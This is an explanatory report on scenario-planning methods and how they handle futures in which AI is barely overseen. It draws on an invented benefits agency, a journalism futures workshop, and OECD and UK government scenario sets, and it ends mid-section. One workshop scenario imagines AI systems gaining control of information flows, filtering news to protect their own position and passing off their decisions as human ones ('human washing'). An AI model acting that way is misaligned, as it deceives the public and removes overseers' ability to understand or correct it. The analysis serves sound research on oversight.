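# Scenario methods for exploring futures in which AI systems operate with little oversight

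## What is a scenario, and what counts as little oversight?

In planning and futures research, a scenario is a structured account of one possible future, written so that people can compare it with others. Organisations use scenarios to prepare for conditions they cannot forecast. A ministry drafting a twenty-year policy might write four contrasting descriptions of the country in 2046 and ask whether the policy would still work in each. Armies, oil companies and governments have used the method for decades, and researchers have recently begun applying it to AI. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computing papers from a ten-year period that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Of these, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of those 21 were published in 2022 or later.

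Some scenario exercises, including the Open Society Foundations' AI in Journalism Futures (2024), explore a future in which AI systems make very important decisions that people rarely check. Such a future is easy to misread, partly because "scenario" has several meanings and partly because people can leave a system unchecked for good or bad reasons.

### Scenarios, forecasts and visions

A prediction is a claim that something will happen. A forecast is a prediction made using a method, usually extrapolation from past data. Aalto University's teaching page *Scenarios* notes that forecasts emphasise accuracy. "By 2035 software will decide 70 per cent of benefit claims without a caseworker" is a forecast, and in 2035 anyone can check whether it was right. A scenario about the same benefits office describes something that could happen, without claiming that it will, and may help the office prepare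 even if events go another way. A vision describes the future its writers want.

*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) states that scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences." It also warns that a planner who runs a forecast with oil at 20 dollars a barrel and again at 40 has only produced two forecasts. To turn them into scenarios, the planner would have to explain what sort of world produces each price.

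Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected more than 400 full and partial definitions of the word and found a good deal of agreement, although scholars often complain that there is none. In their composite definition, a scenario is a story about the future and the outside forces at work there. It describes something possible and plausible, and it belongs to a set whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. (A later section covers the harder question of how people judge plausibility.) By this standard, a single story about unsupervised AI does not qualify, however vivid or well researched it is. Spaniol and Rowland drew mostly on one school, known as intuitive logics, in which groups build scenarios by discussion and interpretation, so the agreement they found is partly agreement within that school.

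Other researchers use the word more loosely. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, let forecasts in, because many practitioners speak that way, while conceding that early developers of the method would have objected. They sort scenarios by the question that the user wants answered, and each of their three types divides in two, as FoAM's *Scenario methods*, a wiki page, lists them:

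- What will happen? Predictive scenarios include plain forecasts and "what-if" studies, which ask what follows if some specified event occurs. A benefits office might estimate its caseload in 2030, with and without a recession.
- What can happen? Exploratory scenarios are either external, about forces that the user does not control, or strategic, about what could follow from the user's own choices. The office might explore several worlds in which software decides most claims.
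- How can we reach a target? Normative scenarios start from a goal. Preserving ones reach it by adjusting present arrangements, and transforming ones by replacing them. The office might fix on a service in which every claimant can get a human hearing, and work back to the steps that would lead there, a procedure called backcasting.

The labels vary by field. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, calls normative scenarios "target-seeking". Most of the scenarios in this report are exploratory, so a writer who describes a world without human checks is neither forecasting nor recommending it.

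Börjeson and colleagues also point out that people use "scenario" both for a future state and for the development that leads to it. This distinction matters a good deal in scenarios about oversight.

### From RAND to Mont Fleur

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, trace the method to the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close military ties, began using it. RAND dates its own early work on scenarios to the late 1950s and the 1960s. Herman Kahn was the central figure there, and he wrote hypothetical accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and grow. The word "scenario" came from the film business. Spaniol and Rowland relay one account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound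 dignified enough, and Kahn liked its emphasis on making a story. Kahn later helped to found the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* describes scenarios as attempts to set out a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, such as the escalation of local violence into a larger war.

Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business. Pierre Wack, who headed the part of Shell's planning group that studied the business environment, gave a first-hand account in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). He argued that forecasts are usually right because they assume tomorrow will resemble today, but that the same assumption makes them fail at large shifts, when a company most needs them. He noted that the median of five prominent forecasts in the summer of 1981 was for US output to grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 per cent.

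Shell's first attempts at an alternative disappointed its planners. In France they combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the fate of the country's restrictive oil rules, into four scenarios, which suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set for top management was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but the managers could not act on it. Wack concluded that planners had to separate what was truly uncertain from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already occurred but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can know days ahead that a flood is coming. Shell tried scenario planning experimentally in 1971, extended it in 1972 and recommended it throughout the group in 1973.

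Shell's apparent readiness for the 1973 oil crisis made the scenario method famous. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, treats the usual success story as partly myth. It dates the first exercise to 1967 and argues that the scenarios were also meant to persuade. In its account, oil producers and environmentalists were both talking about limits, and Shell used the scenarios to present managers, governments and the public with futures in which the oil company still had a virtuous role. I think a scenario can help its writers both think and persuade, so it is useful to know who paid for it.

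The Mont Fleur exercise in South Africa applied the method to politics. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) reprints the original text with a later introduction by Adam Kahane, the facilitator, who came from Shell. Between September 1991 and March 1992, when apartheid was ending but no settlement had been reached, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people met for three three-day workshops. They began with 30 stories, cut them to nine by checking for plausibility and internal consistency, and then narrowed those to four. The group dropped an early story in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate the country, because its author could not persuade the others that it was plausible. Of the final four, Ostrich has the government avoiding a negotiated settlement. In Lame Duck, the transition is slow and indecisive. In Icarus, a new government moves fast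 and spends more than the economy can sustain. Flight of the Flamingos describes gradual, inclusive growth.

Kahane insists on separating the construction of scenarios (what might happen) from creating a vision (what we want to happen) and planning action (what we will do). This separation let people with opposed politics discuss the future without committing themselves. He claims modest effects, chiefly a shared vocabulary and new relationships, and admits that the absence of the Inkatha Freedom Party weakened the project. Kahane is assessing workshops he facilitated, and dozens of other forums were running in South Africa at the time, so nobody can say how much the workshops contributed to the eventual settlement.

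### What human oversight consists of

Human oversight is people's practical ability to observe, understand, correct and stop an AI system's decisions. Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a month, and an AI system reads each claim and decides whether to pay. The agency and all its figures below are invented. Staff can observe the system if they can see what it decided and on what evidence. They understand a decision if they can tell whether it follows from the rules. They can correct it if they have the authority to overturn a refusal and pay the claimant, and they can stop the system if they can suspend it and still get money to people. An agency may have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, many offices could reverse any single refusal but would not know how to run for a week without the software.

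*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter description of oversight while a system runs: monitoring and intervening. It adopts from Sterz and colleagues four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which fatigue can remove), and the motivation to do the job properly. The list is helpful because a job description usually covers only the means to intervene.

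Engineers and regulators often describe a person's position as in, on or out of the "loop". With a human in the loop, a caseworker approves each decision to pay or refuse a claim. With a human on the loop, the system acts alone while a caseworker watches and can step in. With people out of the loop, nobody approves decisions or watches the system. These terms describe how an organisation has arranged the work, but they are a poor guide to how much oversight takes place. A caseworker on the loop who reads a well-chosen sample of claims and can halt payments probably oversees far more than one in the loop who approves every decision without reading the claim.

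### Three ways to check two claims in a hundred

Suppose that caseworkers at the agency really examine only 2 per cent of the decisions, or 2,000 a month. Whether anyone should worry depends on how the agency came to check so few.

The agency may have chosen to have little oversight because it had come to trust the system. Suppose that for the first year, experienced caseworkers decided every claim without seeing the system's answer, and the agency compared the two. Caseworkers had been getting about 4 claims in 100 wrong, and the system got 1 in 100 wrong. The agency then cut back to a random sample, which caseworkers still decide without seeing the system's answer. If the error rate stays at 1 per cent, the sample should turn up about 20 mistakes a month, give or take four or five. If the rate climbs to 3 per cent, it should turn up about 60, too many to attribute to chance. Reading the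 other 98,000 files would cost a great deal and add little to what the agency knows about the system's overall accuracy.

Even here, the sample measures how well the system performs overall but does little for individual claimants. It uncovers 20 of the roughly 1,000 wrong decisions made each month, and the other 980 stand unless the claimant appeals. The sample is also poor at detecting rare failures. If the system wrongly refused all 300 claimants with some uncommon illness, about six would land in the sample, and the agency would not be alarmed to find 26 errors in a month when it expected 20. A careful agency would therefore sample unusual claims more heavily.

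The word "earned" depends on a distinction between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the system without checking it. The system and the organisation that runs it are trustworthy if they deserve that reliance for this task and under these conditions. Staff may trust a poor system because it is quick and writes fluent letters, or distrust a good one for years after a single notorious mistake. They may also keep trusting a system out of habit when it is no longer trustworthy. If parliament changes the eligibility rules in April, last year's comparison no longer shows much about the decisions the system makes in May, and checking only 2 per cent needs a new justification.

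A second agency also examines only 2 per cent of its claims, but through nominal oversight, in which people approve decisions without examining them. Its rules require a caseworker to sign off every claim. Each of its 25 caseworkers signs 200 a day, which leaves about two minutes for a file that may run to thirty pages. Each therefore opens only the four files a day that look odd and clicks through the rest. Suppose the caseworkers overturn 50 decisions a month in total. The agency can then announce that human reviewers agree with the system in 99.95 per cent of cases, but that figure would be much the same whether the system were excellent or terrible. The reviewers did not pick files at random or judge them without seeing the system's decision, so the agency can learn almost nothing from their corrections about the files they never opened. Each refusal also carries a human signature, which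 may discourage a claimant from appealing.

Oversight can be weak even when reviewers are not lazy. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every grade, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were too few and too short to show how caseworkers behave over months, but it seems unlikely that anyone could keep up that effort for a whole working year.

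At a third agency, people have lost the ability to oversee the system. Like the careful agency, it reviews a random 2 per cent of decisions each month. But the caseworkers who once decided claims unaided have retired, and their successors learned the job from the system's own explanations. When a reviewer disagrees with a decision, nobody can establish whether the reviewer or the system is right. Faas and colleagues list this loss of skill, along with over-reliance on AI, among the known side effects of automation. The agency may also be unable to act on the problems it does understand. If it has closed its manual offices, suspending a faulty system means that 100,000 households wait for their money, so managers will tolerate many errors before they suspend it.

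An outsider who saw only the rate of checking could not tell these agencies apart. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would happen if each tried to examine half its claims next month. The agency that trusts its system on good evidence would need to borrow staff, but its reviewers would know what to look for. The agency with nominal oversight would need far more caseworkers and a rule that gave them time to read, and it might find problems it did not expect. At the agency that has lost the ability to judge claims, reviewers would examine 50,000 files and learn little, because people who could judge them would take years to train.

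A scenario that describes only a 2040 in which people no longer check AI decisions omits the history that led there. Planners need that information most, because any of the three histories could have produced this outcome and each calls for a different response.

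## How does a workshop build a future in which AI is barely overseen?

The organisers of AI in Journalism Futures asked every entrant for an outcome and the forces that would bring it about. The Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network, ran the project from January to August 2024 to explore how AI might change the way societies get their information over the next five to 15 years. *AI in Journalism Futures* (Caswell and Fang, 2024) describes the process and its results. It is an insiders' account, since both writers helped to run the workshop, Caswell as the project's lead consultant and Fang as a member of the foundations' staff.

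The process ended with five scenarios. In one, AI systems control most people's news with no meaningful oversight. That scenario came up late, and the earlier steps may have made it less likely to come up at all.

### From 880 stories to 23 clusters

Open Society Foundations' call for applications, *AI in Journalism Futures 2024* (2024), asked for "mini-scenarios" of at most 300 words. Each had to give a timeframe, a specific end state and two to four driving forces, and explain how the forces led to the end state. Small extensions of the present did not qualify. Winners would get a trip to Italy and 1,000 dollars.

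These rules shaped the material before anyone started writing. The driving forces had to relate to what AI could do, now or potentially. Entrants could easily use personalisation or conversational search as a force, but it was harder to use a newspaper sacking half its editors or an editor getting bored with checking. Such things may well decide whether anyone oversees the AI.

The organisers also supplied two sample scenarios. In "News beliefs", AI-made content overwhelms journalism and people split into tribes with their own versions of events. In "Always in the know", publishers use AI to report on nearly everything said in public, and journalists oversee the result. Neither sample has an AI system pursuing aims of its own. People often stay close to the examples they are given, though nobody tested whether these entrants did.

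The call produced 880 usable entries from about 70 countries, with more than half of the applicants coming from journalism or related fields. Personalised information was the most common theme, followed by the mass production of true and false information and the fragmentation of audiences. AI agents and assistants, which carry out tasks for users, came fourth. Caswell and Fang's list of persistent themes does not include humans losing control of AI.

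Judges who did not know the entrants' names then chose 40 of them, about one in 22, using a standard scoring system. The organisers also invited about 20 guests. Selecting entrants this way raises the average quality but can also remove unusual ideas. If the scores followed the published guidelines, entrants needed to be both imaginative and "reasonably grounded", so a strange future with a thin argument would have scored lower than a familiar one with an equally thin argument.

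Before the workshop, the selected authors expanded their stories to about 1,000 words. The organisers ended up with 45 of these longer scenarios, presumably because some guests wrote one too. At this length, a writer who has claimed in 300 words that AI will transform the news must explain which change leads to which, and how the forces affect one another.

The organisers extracted 102 distinct driving forces from the 45 documents and sorted them into 23 clusters. The large clusters covered changes in how publishers make money, dependence on the companies that supply AI, better public understanding through AI reporting, and a society divided by its access and attitudes to AI. Clustering separates a force from the story it came from, so other people can use it without accepting its author's conclusion. But the author's causal argument can get lost. For example, an entrant might have written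 that falling advertising income would leave newspapers with too few editors to read what their AI published. The list of forces might record this only as "decline of advertising", under business models, and omit the effect on editors' ability to check articles.

### Two days in Piedmont

About 60 people met in Piedmont, in northern Italy, on 15 and 16 April 2024. Robert Bood, a professional scenario planner who had helped design the process, facilitated the workshop with Caswell, Fang and other staff. Participants worked in small groups and used the clusters as a starting point for new scenarios.

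The organisers chose the groups, changed them over the two days, and tried to combine expertise with opposing views. Disagreement is useful because it makes people defend steps that their friends would not question. The news-without-journalists scenario, for example, depends on readers accepting news that a machine has gathered and written, but surveys at the time suggested that they did not. Participants generally expected readers to accept it eventually, and cited Wikipedia, which many people distrusted at first. Changing the groups also exposes a draft to people who did not help write it.

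The groups also faced several provocations along the lines of "what are we missing?" To answer such a question, people have to think of something nobody has raised yet, whereas they can sort forces or improve a draft using the ideas they already have. The scenario about unsupervised AI came out of this part of the workshop.

The organisers then had to make a small set of scenarios out of everything they had heard. Miller (2024), in *AI Charges Conversations at International Journalism Festival*, reported that they presented preliminary findings at the festival in Perugia, which took place within days of the workshop. Caswell and Fang published the full version in August. They had checked their groupings with participants during the workshop, but they concede that the notes were incomplete and their own interpretation partly subjective. The five scenarios were:

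- **Machines in the Middle:** AI gathers, writes and delivers most news, and the system can run without journalists.
- **Power Flows to Those Who Know Your Needs:** AI can produce any kind of news for anyone, so whoever knows what each person wants gains power.
- **Omniscience for Me, Noise for You:** some people become far better informed through AI, while others sink into distraction or falsehood.
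- **AI with Its Own Agency and Power:** people lose control and understanding of how information flows.
- **AI on a Leash:** regulators or the public restrict AI, and much of its potential for good and harm goes unrealised.

These scenarios are not strictly alternatives, as Spaniol and Rowland's definition requires them to be. Caswell and Fang think several could happen together and even make one another more likely. In their diagram, "Machines in the Middle" is at the centre, and the last two scenarios represent AI acting with few restrictions or with many. Only those two exclude each other, and even they could perhaps coexist in different countries.

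### Sorting ideas by likeness

Caswell and Fang arrived at the five scenarios through a form of affinity mapping, which groups similar ideas. Jiro Kawakita, a Japanese anthropologist, developed the best-known version, often called the KJ method, in the 1960s. People write each idea on a card, spread the cards out, move similar ones together, and name a group only after it has formed. Faas and colleagues used the technique in their workshops on human oversight. After checking the AI's grades, participants wrote their strategies and problems on sticky notes in as few words as possible, sorted the notes one by one, and looked for relations between the groups.

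Nobody fixes the categories in advance. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of software security in small Danish firms, a single researcher sorted interview quotations this way and kept rearranging them to find gaps and mistakes. The method depends on human judgement about what belongs together. *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026) proposes to approximate that judgement with a language model, but still distinguishes it from a mechanical procedure based on similarity scores.

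Two groups could therefore sort the same cards differently. Suppose a workshop has these five, all invented:

- AI reads every court filing.
- AI transcribes every council meeting.
- Publishers rent their AI from one supplier.
- Advertisers leave news sites.
- Nobody at the paper can explain why the system ran a story.

The court and council cards go together, perhaps under the heading "reporting at scale". The supplier and advertising cards might form a group called "publishers lose their independence". The card about the unexplained story is harder to place. Some people would put it with the supplier card, since a publisher may be unable to inspect a rented system. It would then support a scenario about market power, and the group might never return to the question of who understands the system.

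One remedy is to leave such a card by itself. In *Labeling the Phrases of a Conversational Agent with a Unique Personalized Vocabulary* (2020), a team spent about four hours sorting a chatbot's phrases and left any phrase they could not agree on as a "singleton". They could not measure their overall agreement because the method required them to talk throughout. Singletons keep an odd idea visible, but a project that wants a handful of broad scenarios has little room for them. Caswell and Fang write that they erred on the side of generalisation to get fewer, clearer scenarios.

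The usual alternative is a two-by-two matrix, whose axes, according to Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, are the two most important and most uncertain drivers. Caswell and Fang say they did not use one because they had earlier decided to leave out broad political, economic and environmental factors and concentrate on AI. They do not explain the connection, but such factors often serve as the axes. The workshop's ratings would also have made a matrix difficult to build. Participants rated most of the AI forces high in both impact and likelihood, and a force that everyone expects makes a poor axis because half of the matrix would describe futures they considered unlikely.

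Affinity mapping let the organisers keep many forces in play, but it has no step that supplies a missing idea. *A Framework for Creative-Visualization Opportunities Workshops* (2018) contrasts grouping sticky notes with methods that create ideas. If the organisers had drawn an axis for how far people control AI, someone would have had to write about the uncontrolled end from the start, whereas affinity mapping included it only if someone thought of it.

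### AI with Its Own Agency and Power

In this scenario, consumers, engineers, editors and executives hand over more and more decisions to adaptive AI systems, until people no longer meaningfully control those systems. The systems then direct what information people receive and how they experience it. They pursue very general goals without human oversight, and possibly without human understanding. The scenario involves no sudden takeover by superintelligent machines, and the systems need not be conscious.

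An imaginary newspaper shows how the steps, which Caswell and Fang do not set out, might go. Readers begin by letting an assistant pick their stories. Editors notice that these readers stay longer, so they let the system choose what to cover. Engineers let it adjust its own methods, because its adjustments work better than theirs. Eventually the executives only set a target for reading time and check it every quarter. Each group gives up a little control and gets something in return. The staff can still observe what the system publishes, but they cannot understand its choices or correct more than a few of them, and they cannot stop it without losing the next day's paper.

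While presenting "Power Flows to Those Who Know Your Needs", one team made a case for this kind of delegation. They argued that most people would eventually trust an AI doctor whose patients verifiably did better, and would trust an AI matchmaker or financial adviser in the same way. The team then asked whether people should also trust an AI to vote for them and, if they did, what political journalism would be for. Someone replied that society already depends on people giving up agency, because they specialise and rely on each other. That is reasonable, but a patient who defers to a doctor also relies on the doctor's colleagues, regulators and courts, who can examine what the doctor did, whereas in the scenario nobody is left who could examine the AI.

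Participants imagined good and bad versions of this future. In a good one, AI makes so much information visible that public life has no secrets, and it holds the powerful to account, provided that it has "some of the values of journalism". The good outcome depends heavily on that condition, and people who could not oversee such a system would find it very hard to know whether it was still honest.

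In the bad versions, AI captures everyone's attention and uses it to steer what they buy, love and hate. It might protect its own position by letting through only information favourable to AI. Participants also worried about "human washing", in which an AI passes off its decisions as a person's. Nominal oversight can also make an AI's decision look human without any deception by the AI, as when a caseworker signs a file without reading it.

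In another version, a powerful AI acts independently but serves goals that people have set. Participants thought this version was exceptionally dangerous because those people could gain unprecedented power. It doesn't fit the scenario's premise perfectly, since people still choose the AI's goals, but the lack of oversight would be much the same for everyone else.

#### Where the goals might come from

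Participants discussed where AI systems' goals would come from if nobody directed them. Some mentioned an AI that defends its own interests, or the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal so thoroughly that it causes disaster. Most of the discussion was about more ordinary sources.

Caswell and Fang think the most likely explanation may be "legacy goals", which are left over from what people built into earlier generations of AI. These goals can be explicit, such as the quantity that engineers train a model to maximise, or implicit, such as biases from the choice of training data or a system's standing instructions. At the imaginary newspaper, the reading-time target could outlast everyone who remembered why the paper had adopted it. This explanation is easier to believe than the others because it doesn't require the machine to have a new motive.

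An AI might also infer what people collectively wanted from what human societies published before AI, and pursue that. Or complicated feedback loops might cause its goals to drift, with chaotic results. The most comforting possibility was an AI devoted to human flourishing, but one participant remarked that it might best promote flourishing by restricting what people could know.

#### Weak signals

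Caswell and Fang report three small developments that might show the scenario has begun:

- People delegate more daily tasks to AI, including choosing their news and judging whether information is any good.
- News channels appear that AI has set up and runs on its own initiative, as opposed to channels that people assemble with AI.
- An AI "wins" at politics, perhaps with a human politician as its front.

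Delegation is the easiest sign to see. Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) describes search engines turning into answer engines, which present content in a chat window. At a Nordic conference covered in Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026), Fang described a market in which AI agents stand between publishers and their audiences. But we would also expect more delegation under "Machines in the Middle" or "Power Flows to Those Who Know Your Needs", so it is weak evidence of which future is arriving. A more telling sign would be publishers losing the ability to explain or reverse what their systems do.

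An AI-run channel or politician would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders would struggle to recognise either, because they would need to show that no person was behind the channel or that the politician was not making the decisions. If human washing were common, this evidence would be hardest to spot just when the scenario was furthest along.

#### Why it stayed in the set

The final set includes the scenario because there was rough consensus that it looked unlikely at the time but was possible within 15 years and could have very significant consequences. In some of the group discussions, participants doubted that AI could develop its own agency. Caswell and Fang call this the most speculative conversation of the workshop but write that most participants took it seriously. Many said that progress since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made them reconsider whether superintelligent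 or self-directed AI was plausible.

### AI on a Leash

In "AI on a Leash", people deliberately leave some of AI's capabilities unused. The restrictions come from the state, industry rules or large numbers of people who refuse to take part. Participants discussed the refusers at length, calling them "AI refuseniks" and "neo-luddites" and imagining a kind of "AI veganism" that others might come to admire. The weak signals included draft laws in several countries, the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, and people withdrawing from social media and the news.

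People keep the ability to say no, which is the main contrast with "AI with Its Own Agency and Power." Participants wanted that ability but had trouble describing how to use it. One said it was hard to finish the sentence "There ought to be a law that…" Participants also pointed out that competition between countries, companies and individuals works against restraint.

Restricting AI is different from overseeing it, however. A country could strictly limit where AI may be used and still know very little about what it does there. The most concrete legal proposals concerned copyright, and would limit what AI could read but not what it decided. Readers who refuse AI news avoid its mistakes but do not discover or correct them for anyone else. Some proposals came closer to oversight. Publishers could disclose their models and instructions and submit to inspections, or the law could give regulators'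 own AI tools access to companies' systems. This last idea, "AI checking AI", would still need people who could tell whether the checking tool worked.

### What the late arrival suggests

Most of the ideas in the scenario "AI with Its Own Agency and Power" came up without the provocation. Entrants had written about AI agents, and people elsewhere in the workshop discussed newsrooms without journalists and the habit of deferring to machines. But these ideas mostly appeared in stories about convenience, jobs or commercial power. Loss of control became a separate scenario only when the groups had to ask what they had left out.

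This suggests that groups can miss such a future even when they know all its parts. A gradual loss of oversight has no obvious event to write a story around, and every step also fits a more familiar story. Caswell and Fang found that almost all participants expected AI to transform the news, yet many of their scenarios kept the familiar websites, fixed articles and search traffic. The number of journalists present may partly explain this. Participants may also have been cautious, since people at the workshop remarked that conversations about AI's effect on journalism were "more radical" in private.

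The starting question also seems to matter. *Journalistic Agency and Power in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from theories of institutions and agency and outlines three scenarios in which authority over decisions passes progressively to technology. The scholars were studying who decides from the beginning, so they didn't need a late provocation to raise the question.

The unfamiliar future can get less attention again after the workshop. When members of the organising team wrote about the workshop for a general audience in Prospect's *AI is the media's chance to reinvent itself*, they led with news made without journalists and gave AI systems that follow their own agendas only a few words in brackets. The essay was mainly an argument about public service media, so this choice may reflect its purpose.

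Participants may have raised uncontrolled AI late for other reasons. They may have considered it earlier and thought it too improbable to pursue. Or any group that is asked "what are we missing?" often enough may come up with something extreme, in which case the repeated question explains the timing better than a blind spot does. One workshop cannot settle this, especially since it had no comparison group and the people who designed the prompts also interpreted the answers. *A Human-written Preface* (Caswell, 2025) describes the 2025 repeat, but AI agents took the participants' place, so the repeat does not show what a second group of people would do.

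Someone could learn more from the 880 original entries, which the organisers planned to publish in anonymised form. If dozens of them described people losing control of AI, then the idea was lost during selection or sorting. If almost none did, the entrants had probably not thought of it or had not considered it worth a 300-word entry. A better test would be to run the same workshop with several groups, give only some of them a sample scenario in which AI acts alone, and vary how early the facilitators ask what is missing.

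## How do analysts turn uncertainties into a set of scenarios?

When workshop participants sort ideas by similarity, the final set includes only futures that somebody thought of. Analysts can reduce this dependence by listing the main uncertainties first and then going through their possible combinations. A group can do this on a flip chart with two uncertainties, but five or six produce so many combinations that analysts need a rule for discarding some. In the most demanding technique, analysts also judge how strongly each factor influences the others, which requires a computer for all but very simple examples.

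### Two axes, four worlds

A two-by-two matrix crosses two uncertainties, each with two outcomes. Suppose planners in a ministry that pays benefits choose public trust in AI decisions and the strength of human oversight. They then have four worlds to write about:

| | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Claimants accept most decisions, and staff can find and reverse the bad ones. | Claimants accept decisions that nobody can properly examine. |
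| **Low trust** | Staff can find and reverse bad decisions, but claimants still appeal and ask for a person. | Claimants distrust the decisions and have no way round them. |

The bottom right box is probably the most useful because it makes the group describe people who distrust the software but must accept its decisions, since the ministry has closed its offices. Without the matrix, the group might describe only the more obvious world, in which oversight lapses because everyone trusts the machine. The two worlds need different policies. Publishing the system's error rate might make a complacent public pay attention, but people who already distrust the system need a way to appeal its decisions.

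The matrix omits other differences. It puts an agency with nominal oversight in the same column as an agency whose caseworkers no longer know how to judge a claim, although the two need different remedies. The planners also assumed weak oversight at the start, so the matrix can help them explore its consequences but not its causes.

The two axes may also not be independent. For example, a regulator that finds errors and publishes them strengthens oversight but may well reduce trust for a while. Anything left off the axes, such as who pays when the system is wrong, has to be the same in all four worlds or vary as the writer chooses. A third axis would raise the number of worlds to eight and a fourth to sixteen, so groups usually stop at two. Shell's disappointing French scenarios also had only two axes.

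The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, used a matrix to discuss how the world might govern AI. Its Global Strategy Group worked through a set of scenarios on 15 and 16 October 2024 (OECD, 2024). Governments from outside the OECD, business representatives and trade unions joined the first part of the meeting, and the member countries then discussed what the scenarios meant for the organisation. Scenarios from the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures were a key input (OECD, 2025).

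One axis was "safety and responsibility" and the other was "inclusion and access". The OECD explains that in the ideal scenario, global governance secures both, and trustworthy AI benefits everyone. In the worst case, governance secures neither, and in each of the other two scenarios it secures one at the expense of the other.

Nearly everyone wants more of both things, so people can rank the corners without discussion. That makes the matrix less useful for preparing for the unexpected, as does the ideal corner, which gives a planner little to prepare for. The matrix also mixes a vision with an exploration, which Kahane carefully kept separate at Mont Fleur. However, the participants had come to discuss what governance should aim for, and the two mixed corners gave them a trade-off to debate. The OECD also used the matrix as a guide and did not confine the scenarios to it.

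Human oversight would fall under "safety and responsibility", along with much else. The safe end of the axis could therefore include both a system that works well although nobody checks it and one that works well because people constantly correct it.

Two years later, the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) used an even simpler structure. Its four scenarios lie along one line, on which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and each has variations. At the expert group's meeting in November 2024, members had proposed rigorous scenarios of what AI could do, as a base for later work on health, education or the media. A single line suits that purpose, but people could stop checking AI at any point along it, so a planner can learn little about oversight from the line alone.

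### Thirty-two combinations cut to five

Morphological analysis allows for more uncertainties. Analysts list the possible values of each one and remove the inconsistent combinations. In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, carried out a version of this analysis, described in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office drew on more than 70 experts and worked quickly to have results ready for the AI Safety Summit that November.

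The office began with 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five: what AI can do, who controls and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each of the five, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. It called this an "unrealistically binary simplification", but needed it to keep the number of combinations manageable. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.

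The analysts tested each outcome against every outcome on the other axes, 40 pairs in all, so they did not have to judge each of the 32 combinations as a whole. If two outcomes could not occur together, they removed the eight combinations that contained that pair. The office's test left 13 combinations. Experts then voted, and the office chose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough.

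The pairwise test saves a lot of work, but one mistaken judgement can remove a quarter of the possible futures. For example, an expert might reasonably say that people would not rely heavily on unsafe AI. The five scenarios from 2023 fit that view. When the office later scored them from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, the two that scored lowest for safety, 1 and 2, scored only 2 and 3 for use. In the office's 2026 set, however, a scenario called Take-Off combines the lowest possible score for security with a 4 for adoption. Either the pairwise test or the vote could have excluded such a scenario in 2023.

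Voting on which scenarios are interesting introduces its own bias, because interest is partly a matter of taste, whereas experts can at least argue about coherence. A scenario in which people slowly do less checking of AI systems seems likely to get few votes because it lacks a dramatic crisis.

### The 2026 scores

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set using what the office describes as the same method. The set now has six uncertainties because the office separated the effect on jobs from the extent of AI use. The office also rewrote every narrative and added Augmented Growth, a scenario with new themes, to balance risks and opportunities better. In 2023 it had deliberately left out largely benign futures. The coherence test could not have settled either choice, because hopeful and grim scenarios can be equally coherent.

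Each axis now runs from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

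Each number marks a position between two plausible extremes for 2030, so a 1 for Capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and a 1 for Adoption still means widespread use. Whether a high number is desirable depends on the uncertainty. A 5 for Security means that AI systems act as intended and stay under human control, while a 5 for Labour displacement means that they mostly replace workers. For Distribution and model access, 1 means that a few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI, and 5 means that many compete and everyone can afford access.

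Six axes with five positions each allow 15,625 combinations, or 64 using only the extremes, so five scenarios cover very few of the possibilities. No scenario in the table combines a Capability score of 3 or more with an Adoption score below 4, because the office generally assumed that better AI would lead to wider use. It acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this. The 2023 set included a scenario with capable AI and low use, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. A ministry that wants to consider very capable AI that people are reluctant to use would now have to write that scenario itself.

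#### Oversight has no axis of its own

The office's 2026 glossary advises that axes should be independent of one another. This makes more sense if it means that no axis should include part of what another measures. If it meant that any outcome on one axis could occur with any outcome on another, morphological analysis would have no combinations to remove. The office followed the advice when it gave jobs a separate axis, but it did not do the same for oversight.

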